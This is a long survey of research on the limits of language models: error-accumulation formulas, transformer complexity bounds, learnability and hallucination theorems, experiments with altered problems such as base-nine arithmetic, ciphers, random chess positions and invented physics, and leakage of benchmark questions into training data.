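Experimenters gave 14 models puzzles drawn from 259 instances. The default answer appeared once in 13,300 answers to puzzles whose rules excluded it. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Models that write out their reasoning did much better. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer directly, solved almost none of the puzzles, while the much smaller gpt-oss 20B reasoned first and solved 97% of the basic set. When the experimenters raised the limit for four models from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens, the models' correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

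These results count against the idea that a language model can only give the completion that comes most naturally to it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model could do what Einstein did. Shi and colleagues supplied the rules, whereas Einstein had to work out what a new theory should satisfy. The researchers also fixed the kind of structure the answer could be and knew the correct answer in advance. They did not measure what makes someone start looking for a new theory when the old one seems to work. Because the rules of each puzzle allow only one answer, a model can find it by deduction, which Zahavy already accepts that language models can do.

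## Mathematical arguments about what these systems can compute and learn

Some sceptics offer proofs as well as thought experiments. Critics seldom find errors in the mathematics, but they dispute whether the assumptions describe any system that people actually build.

### Accumulating errors

LeCun's argument that errors accumulate takes one line. Suppose that each token has a probability e of being a mistake, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake spoils the answer. An answer of n tokens is then correct only if n independent events all go well:

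P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Lowering e only delays this decline, because the chance of success still falls to a half at about 0.69/e tokens. At an error rate of one in 100,000 tokens, that happens at about 69,000 tokens, and an agent can write more than that on a long task.

Mistakes are not spread evenly across tokens, however. The preceding text almost determines many tokens, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. If only one token in a hundred is a real decision, and the model gets 1% of those decisions wrong, then a 1,000-token answer contains ten decisions and is correct about 90% of the time.

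The assumption that one mistake is fatal matters more. Suppose that a model on the right track makes a mistake with probability e at each token, and that a model that has gone wrong corrects itself with probability r at each later token. Over a long answer, the chance that it is on the right track settles at r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 this is 91%, and it does not keep falling as the answer gets longer. Pretraining gives a model little practice at such corrections, because people usually delete their mistakes before they publish. Kalai and Vempala (2023) remark in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model is unlikely to break off and say that it does not know if its training data contain no retractions. Reinforcement learning does give it practice, because it rewards any attempt that ends in the right answer, including one that went wrong halfway and recovered.

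A checker can help even more. If it tests the work after every 100 tokens and the model redoes any block that fails, then at e = 0.01 each block takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the 1,000-token answer takes about 2,700 tokens. If the checker could check only complete answers, the model would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens. Long computer programs and proofs suit this method because a computer can test them piece by piece.

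Neither remedy works when a model can't detect its own errors. If an error comes from something the model learned incorrectly, the model may well repeat it on review, in which case r is close to zero and LeCun's formula applies again. The formula therefore describes systems without self-correction or outside checks. Measurements of reliability on long tasks can show how closely current agents resemble such systems.

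Kalai and Vempala also reject the idea that writing one token at a time is a flaw in itself. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token, so a perfect model of documents could also write token by token. They concede that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, may lack the computing power to determine that a sentence it has begun has no true ending.

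### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes text in successive layers, and in each layer every position in the text gathers information from other positions. The model's designers fix the number of layers in advance. The model does more parallel computation for a prompt of 100,000 tokens than for a prompt of ten, but it goes through the same number of layers before producing the next token.

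Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything a transformer network can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length, as long as the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The components include threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the network's number of layers stays fixed as n grows, and that each of its internal numbers has on the order of log n binary digits.

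The main step is to translate each transformer layer into part of a circuit. A number with about log n binary digits has only about n possible values, or some fixed power of n, so a circuit of moderate size can store a table of any function of it. The network also adds up n such numbers and divides, and threshold gates can do both in a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of transformer layers therefore becomes a fixed number of circuit layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to internal numbers far more precise than is practical, so extra precision does not remove the limit.

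Addition and multiplication of numbers of any length are in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain why a model gets a sum wrong. It does show how transformers differ from n-gram models, older programs that predict each word from only the previous few. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) interprets the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a comparison with n-gram models, which cannot add arbitrary integers.

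Tracking a series of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a player must report their final order after a list of n swaps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this in one pass for lists of every length if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe. But it can do this by writing down the order after each swap, because each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved a general version of this result. With slight changes to the architecture, transformers that write out intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the length of the input, provided that the number of written tokens may also grow as any power of that length.

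The one-pass theorem fits real transformers quite well, but it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. For a list of realistic length, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds would cover a million swaps, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 96 layers. Training isn't guaranteed to find this method, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a particular model will fail at a particular length.

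Merrill and Sabharwal see the limit as a tradeoff for parallelism. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because thousands of processors can share the work at once, and any other design that allows this will probably have similar limits. Reasoning models perform the missing steps by writing them out, which takes time and money.

### Whether anyone can learn human behaviour from examples

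A network may be able to carry out a procedure that no training method could find. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that this is the case for human-like behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free data, any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Each item of data pairs a situation s, coded as a string of n bits, with something a person did in it. Out of all possible behaviours B, a subset B_s counts as human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, within some maximum length, such that

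Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, and the engineer may fail most of the time. According to the theorem, no method can meet these conditions in polynomial time, assuming standard conjectures about which problems are hard.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable. But anyone with Dr Ingenia's learning method could solve it by running the method on the examples and testing the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program clearly beat a coin toss, the first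 case would hold, and otherwise the second would. The learning method therefore cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations.

The proof's weak point is its assumption about where the data come from. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof needs a learning method that works for any data a fast program could generate. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a great deal of structure, as when someone's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The theorem shows that some sources are unlearnable, such as labels produced by a cryptographic function, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

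Guerzhoy adds that every step of the argument still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same steps would even imply that learning whether an image is brighter or darker than a set level is intractable. The ImageNet networks succeeded partly because their architecture suited natural images, so a proof about human behaviour would have to rule out a design similarly suited to that behaviour.

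Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their data source isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this still admits data that no human would produce. He also considers repairing the argument by noting that people can follow any algorithm they are taught, so their behaviour may include patterns that are impossible to learn. But people need pen and paper for long algorithms, and if the data include their written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. Guerzhoy concludes only that the question is open, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

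In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time, then its appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless the usual conjectures about hard problems are false. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the task is beyond every physical process, but it has less force against a forecast for the next few decades, because evolution had billions of years.

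Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be about how closely a system resembles people, not how capable it is. A system that wrote better software than any human would fail Dr Ingenia's test if it didn't work the way people do, but it could still meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

### Falsehoods and discoveries

Some facts follow no rule that a system could learn. Kalai and Vempala give the invented example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model has no way to work this out if it wasn't in the training data. They prove that a well-calibrated model must make up facts of this kind at a predictable rate.

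They assume that the training documents are a random sample from a fixed source, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all of these facts are true. They also assume that possible falsehoods outnumber truths by at least e^s to one, and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another, a condition called regularity. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in the source.

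A monofact is a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data. Let M be the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, n. A statistical rule known as the Good–Turing estimate says that M is roughly the chance that the next document will contain a fact nobody has seen yet. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings were of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

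Rate of falsehoods ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Unseen facts make up about M of the source, so a calibrated model must assign about the same total probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model has no way to distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If a million documents contain 200,000 monofacts, and falsehoods outnumber truths by far more than a million to one, then with 99% confidence a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods at least 19% of the time when it produces statements of this kind.

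Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that falsehoods are inevitable. A model can decline to answer, and later training can make it more truthful but less well calibrated, as happened with GPT-4. The theorem also gives no reason for a model to be wrong about facts that occur many times in its training data, or about systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523. Models do still get arbitrary facts wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that answer prompts, reports that none of three popular models gave the correct title of Kalai's dissertation when asked. The formula predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. In the experiments of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the numerical relationship varied considerably with the model and the data.

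Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration doesn't help a model avoid falsehoods if it says anything new. If at most K of the |U| unseen statements are true and all are equally plausible, then each is true with probability at most K/|U|, so on average at least 1 − K/|U| of a model's new statements are false. This result depends on the regularity assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible, so it doesn't prove that language models can't say anything both new and true. Someone who has seen many correct sums, for example, has good reason to prefer 36 + 59 = 95 to 36 + 59 = 40, even if both are unfamiliar. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback about what is true could reduce falsehoods while leaving a model free to innovate.

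Science also gives people reasons to prefer some unseen statements to others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) revises the framework to allow for this. It defines a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. Under the original assumptions, the total probability a model gives to discoveries is at most about e^(−s), or one in a million if there are a million falsehoods for every truth. The same bound would apply to a human scientist who learned from the same data, which suggests that the assumptions don't suit science.

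The revised version adds a frontier, a set of unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling. Each is true with a probability between α and β. Let γ be the average probability of truth among the frontier statements that a model actually produces. Then

Discoveries : falsehoods on the frontier = γ : (1 − γ)

A model that picks conjectures with a 10% chance of being true makes nine false ones for each discovery. It could choose safer conjectures, at 90%, and make nine discoveries for each falsehood, but these would mostly be small advances. The authors suggest that discoveries often come from abduction, the kind of guess that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. Their theorem doesn't say how a model comes to favour the frontier. It takes as given the share ρ of the model's unseen statements that fall outside it. If the model is well calibrated and the training set is large,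 then approximately

α(1 − ρ)M ≤ expected rate of discovery ≤ βM

With M = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries. Monofacts thus raise the limit on discoveries as well as the number of falsehoods, because both come from what is missing from the training data.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on sets with different shares of monofacts. In one task, the model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to give the exact formula of a material that entered a database after the model's training data ended. In the other, it had to find a single edit that would give a stretch of DNA a specified activity. Success rose with the share of monofacts in both tasks. More reasoning raised overall success but did not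 remove the trend. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened and the trend disappeared. In a further test on materials, falsehoods also rose with the share of monofacts.

These results support the practical advice to include rare examples in training data. They support the theorem less strongly, because M measures what the training data leave out of the world's facts only if the data are a random sample. Here the experimenters chose the examples to reach a set value of M. The tasks were also narrower than most scientific discovery, because the prompt specified the goal and an exact answer already existed.

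### Practical limits

Together, the four results put limits on a system that answers in one pass, can't test its work and has no basis for choosing one new statement over another. Developers can loosen these limits, but this requires longer reasoning, more attempts and more checking. A system whose conjectures are right one time in ten needs about ten checks per discovery. That takes little effort when a computer can check the proofs, as it has for several that AI found in 2026, but much more when each candidate needs weeks in a laboratory. This is a reason to expect faster progress in proofs and software than in work where mistakes take a lot of time or money to detect. More computation also can't recover an arbitrary fact that nobody recorded.

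None of the results gives a date for AGI or shows that it is impossible. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments, once stated precisely, amount to the claim that models can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. No one has proved this for the abilities that make up general intelligence, and for now the only way to investigate it is to test what trained models can do.

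## Experiments with altered and unfamiliar problems

In most experiments on pattern-matching, researchers take a kind of problem that language models solve well and change some detail, but not the underlying rule, so that the new version is rarer in human text. A model that follows a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on similar examples should do worse on the new one. The size of the drop indicates how much the model relies on those examples.

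Addition in base nine is a simple case because only the carrying rule changes. A column carries at nine instead of ten, so 36 + 58 is 105, while someone who relies on decimal sums will answer 94.

A drop in accuracy on an altered problem is good evidence of reliance on familiar examples only if the model understood the changed rule and the new version is no harder in itself. An experimenter can test understanding with an easy question, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (the answer is 20). It is much harder to show that the two versions are equally difficult, and most disputes about these experiments are about whether they are.

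### Unusual number bases, rare ciphers and reversed facts

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three other models altered versions of 11 tasks. The addition task had 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10, 74.0% in base 16, 60.2% in base 8, 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. It also answered at least 90% of the easy check questions correctly in every base. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text because programmers use them, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to 10.

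If GPT-4 added column by column and made slips at a constant rate, its accuracy on four-digit sums should be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums, which have half as many columns. In base 9, its two-digit score of 38.6% predicts 14.9% on four digits, and it scored 14.6%. But in base 16, its two-digit score of 74.0% predicts 54.8%, and it scored only 9.1%. It also scored below the prediction in bases 8, 10 and 11, so a carrying procedure with random slips fits only one of the five bases.

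GPT-4 did much better with worked examples. After seeing 16 solved two-digit sums, it reached 99.9% in base 8 and between 86% and 89% in bases 9, 11 and 16. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand sums, so GPT-4 could use a fairly general method that it had mostly failed to use unprompted. Its accuracy fell further on some of the other tasks. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when Wu and colleagues told it to number the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. It correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped places (guessing would have scored 50%). Wu and colleagues concluded that these models both reason and recite.

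In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that training a system to predict internet text would make it better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4's results on shift ciphers fit this prediction. These ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and people write most about shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A general decoding procedure would work equally well for all three shifts. GPT-4 also sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%.

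"Embers of Autoregression" also predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in one cipher when they were ordinary sentences, but 13% when they were improbable strings of words. People decoding a message also guess upcoming words from what would make sense, but they are less likely to replace a sentence about planning with one about the apocalypse, as GPT-4 did in one published example.

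The reversal curse is a language model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned. Berglund and colleagues named it in a 2023 paper, after finding that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. On the web, people write that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer far more often than they write that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. Models trained on invented facts in one direction also failed to answer in the other. But a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the failure is in recall rather than logic. People have a mild version of the same problem, and can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards.

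OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, closed much of the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked it to form words from the first letters of a list of words and then from the second letters. GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. They then made some of the tests harder to find out whether they had become too easy. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. Reinforcement learning had therefore reduced the effects of pretraining but not removed them.

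### Irrelevant clauses and longer puzzles

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school arithmetic problems into templates to change the names and numbers or add a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. New numbers lowered accuracy somewhat, and irrelevant clauses lowered it much more. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) cites a drop of more than 60 percentage points as a sign that such models mostly match symbols. But that figure comes from a small model, and o1-preview lost 17.5 points. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem usually matters, so some might subtract the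 five kiwis too. Without a human comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the drop is peculiar to language models.

Other researchers at Apple made puzzles larger rather than less familiar. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3, on four puzzles of adjustable size. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which the researchers interpreted as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

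One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objects that the models had to write out every move. At ten tokens per move, fifteen disks would take over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. It also points out that no model could have passed some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, because they have no solution. It adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a river crossing takes few moves but requires a search.

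Accuracy can also fall to zero because small errors accumulate, as in LeCun's formula. If a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will solve about 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and under 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. The graph would look like a sudden loss of ability, although the solver's reliability at each move never changed. The replies don't explain everything, because one of the reasoning models also failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs of travellers, which takes only 11 moves. But they undermine the claim that the collapse on long puzzles shows a limit on reasoning, partly because a model that can write and run a short program doesn't need to list a million moves itself.

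### A graded test with chess positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker varied the familiarity of chess positions while keeping the rules the same. They used 500 positions at each of three levels. The familiar positions came from standard openings, and each had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. To make the intermediate positions, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any position that was in the database. For the unfamiliar positions, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

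Each model received a position and had to recommend the best move. The researchers then used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to measure how much the move worsened the player's position. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn:

loss = value before the move − value after it, limited to between 0 and 1,000

A loss under 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and a loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as 1,000. To summarise how performance changes with familiarity, Pleiss and colleagues define a generalisation ratio:

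R_gen = average loss on unfamiliar positions / average loss on familiar positions

A ratio of 1 means that a model plays equally well in both. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the ratio of average losses was R_gen = 838.03 / 55.53 ≈ 15.1. The table gives the results for moves written as pairs of squares, such as e2e4, with ratios calculated the same way.

| Model | Loss, familiar | Loss, intermediate | Loss, unfamiliar | Legal moves, unfamiliar | R_gen |
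|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648.17 | 893.35 | 989.46 | 4.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 174.52 | 514.16 | 849.37 | 32.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.53 | 440.76 | 838.03 | 35.0% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.29 | 69.54 | 286.80 | 87.6% | 30.9 |

Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 was the only GPT model to beat a player who picks legal moves at random, and it did so only in familiar positions. Illegal moves account for part of the models' poor results against random play, since the random player never makes one. When Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did about four times as well as random play in familiar positions, but no better than random in unfamiliar ones.

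The ratio is a poor guide to which model generalises best. GPT-3.5 has the ratio closest to 1 because it played terribly everywhere, while GPT-5 with moderate reasoning has the worst ratio although it played best in every class. Pleiss and colleagues warn that the ratio is meaningful only if a model beats random play in familiar positions, which excludes GPT-3.5. The random boards may also simply be harder. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 3.91 in its best class to 53.73 in its worst, a ratio of nearly 14. A ratio of 15 therefore can't by itself show that a language model only recalls.

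Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves, because a player who knows the rules can apply them on any board. This is their best argument, but the player to move was also in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. Most moves are illegal for a player in check, who must make a move that ends it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check. Where it was not, it made them in only 0.9%, so it applied the rules almost perfectly to boards that nobody had ever seen. GPT-4o, which answers directly, failed more generally. Even when positions with check are excluded, its rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones.

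Whether reasoning helps more in familiar or unfamiliar positions depends on how one measures it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one. Each 1,000 tokens reduced its loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and 3.8% in unfamiliar ones, and Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But in centipawns, each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by roughly 12 in familiar positions and 32 in unfamiliar ones, where the starting loss was much higher. They prefer percentages because of that difference in starting loss, which is reasonable, but a conclusion about how reasoning works shouldn't depend on the choice of measure.

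They also compared models from different companies, each at its lowest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2% and 72.0%. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off Claude's answer in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions, and its rate was 54.3% when these were excluded. GPT-5's rate in unfamiliar positions fell from 65% to about 12% when it could reason, so these figures are weak evidence of what Gemini and Claude could do at higher settings. All three companies have since released stronger models.

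### Invented laws of physics

Zhang's experiment with invented physics was more open-ended, because the models had to discover the unfamiliar rules themselves. Zhang wrote 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of how things behave in each of three worlds. In the first, a force produces a speed instead of an acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke naturally rises. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum and the temperature of a cup.

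Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every world five times. In each attempt, the model first inferred rules from the descriptions, then rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, then used them to make predictions about new situations, and finally reviewed its own work for errors. Each of these four stages took place in a new session, and the model saw only its own earlier answers. To pass, it had to succeed at the first three stages, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be concise and well organised. Together, the models passed 6 of 15 attempts in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World.

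In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. On content alone, the models passed 9 of the 15 attempts. Gemini's failures fit the sceptics' prediction better, since it went back to the ordinary law, F = ma, in four of its five attempts. In Aristotle's world, the models often used later ideas, such as density. The scoring was strict, because Zhang had banned a list of modern terms and counted a term against a model even if the model used it only to say that it didn't apply.

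In 60 numerical predictions about Decay World, the models always got the direction of a change right but got the ratio wrong in 23. They usually went wrong by assuming that energy shrinks by 1% per second and working out everything else from that. In one of Zhang's descriptions, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, as the rule requires (10 × 0.99^100 ≈ 3.7). The energy of a spring depends on the square of its swing, so a model that applied the 1% to energy would predict 10 × √(0.99^100) ≈ 6.1 cm. This is evidence that familiar physics interferes with applying the new rule. The models weren't simply recalling answers, though, because getting 6.1 takes some physics, and they got the other 37 predictions right.

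The score of 0 out of 15 is also partly due to the pass mark, which required an attempt to get four numerical predictions right as well as everything else. If each prediction has a 62% chance of being right, the chance of getting all four is about 14%, so even a model that made no other mistakes would succeed about twice in 15 attempts. The last stage showed a more consistent weakness. When an attempt contained an error, the model's own review usually reported none, in 5 of 6 cases in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's and 10 of 15 in Decay World. A system that overlooks its own errors so often will gain little from checking its own work. Five attempts per model in each world are too few to rank the models, and Zhang doesn't claim otherwise.

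### How people do on altered problems

A drop in accuracy distinguishes language models from people only if people don't show a similar drop. Wu and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that people would also do worse at arithmetic in base nine when short of time, but could get it right with enough time to think and revise.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with models on puzzles such as "If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" Most people answer ijkm. The researchers then shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and showed the new order to 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest puzzles, people remained accurate while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On more complex puzzles, both did badly with the ordinary alphabet as well as the altered ones.

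Their number puzzles show that an unfamiliar appearance doesn't always lower the models' scores. Each puzzle was a grid of digits with one cell missing, normally at the bottom right. Moving the empty cell sharply lowered the models' scores but didn't affect people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. The models had apparently learned something about the pattern in the grid that they could still use when the symbols changed, but they had also come to depend on where the answer usually goes.

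*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers another explanation for the models' errors on the letter puzzles. In a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to count along the list to find which letter comes two places after another, and GPT-4 counted badly. When it could write and run code to find the letters' positions, it did roughly as well as people. This suggests that GPT-4 could work out the analogy but couldn't count accurately enough to apply it. The explanation works best for puzzles with larger steps along the alphabet. It is weaker for Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles, which needed only the next or previous letter, because the models usually answered correctly when asked for those letters directly.

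The people in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment also had more time to work out each answer, about 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles, whereas the models answered at once. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left step-by-step prompts and reasoning models for later work. Their experiment therefore fairly compares people with the pretrained and instruction-tuned models of 2023, but not with systems that reason before answering.

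Nobody has yet tested people on the random chess positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan, in which novices and experts looked for checks on a simplified board. Unfamiliar letters in place of the usual symbols slowed them down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. That supports the view that people follow the rules even when a problem looks unfamiliar. But the language models received each position as a line of text instead of a board, with letters for the pieces and digits for the number of empty squares between them. In a fair test, people would choose a legal move from that line without drawing the board, and many would probably make mistakes.

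If a model could only recall stored answers, its accuracy on altered problems should fall to the level of guessing. That happened in a few cases, such as GPT-4 with the swapped chess pieces or a cipher with a shift of 2. More often, accuracy fell only partway, and it rose when the model saw examples or could reason before answering. This pattern fits a system that has learned general methods but applies them unreliably, especially when a wrong answer is more familiar than the right one.

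*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) measured that competition by altering facts in database tables and asking questions whose answers depended on the altered entries. When the question only required looking up one cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with true and altered tables. Its accuracy was 10.1 points lower with altered tables when it had to combine entries, and 18.9 points lower when the reasoning was longer. Stronger models did better on the long questions but were still less accurate with altered tables. By contrast, the leading models that Shi and colleagues tested almost always found the unfamiliar answer to their set puzzles, which were short and stated every rule in the prompt.

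## Leaked test answers and tests built to resist memorisation

A model can also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Developers collect text from the web, which may include the test file or a blog post or lesson that works through one of the questions. Practice questions for later training can include close copies of test questions, and a developer may add test questions on purpose to raise a score. Researchers call all of this contamination. Deleting exact copies doesn't fully prevent it, because a paraphrase or translation also gives away the answer.

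### How researchers detect leaked questions

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for the test questions. Most developers don't, so researchers search the web instead, which shows only that a model could have seen a question. They can also hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it, or reword the question and see whether accuracy falls. Some compare scores on questions published before and after the training data's cutoff date. This works only if the two sets are equally hard. If contest problems get harder every year, scores on the newer ones will fall even if nothing leaked.

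In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) applied the first three methods to MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects, 513 in all, and tested six models from 2024 and 2025. In the web search, they counted a question as leaked if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions had leaked. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six questions out of nine.

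They estimate that leakage raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the field, but they assumed this effect rather than measuring it. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the leak rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04), so the estimate would be the same even if the models had learned nothing from the leaked answers.

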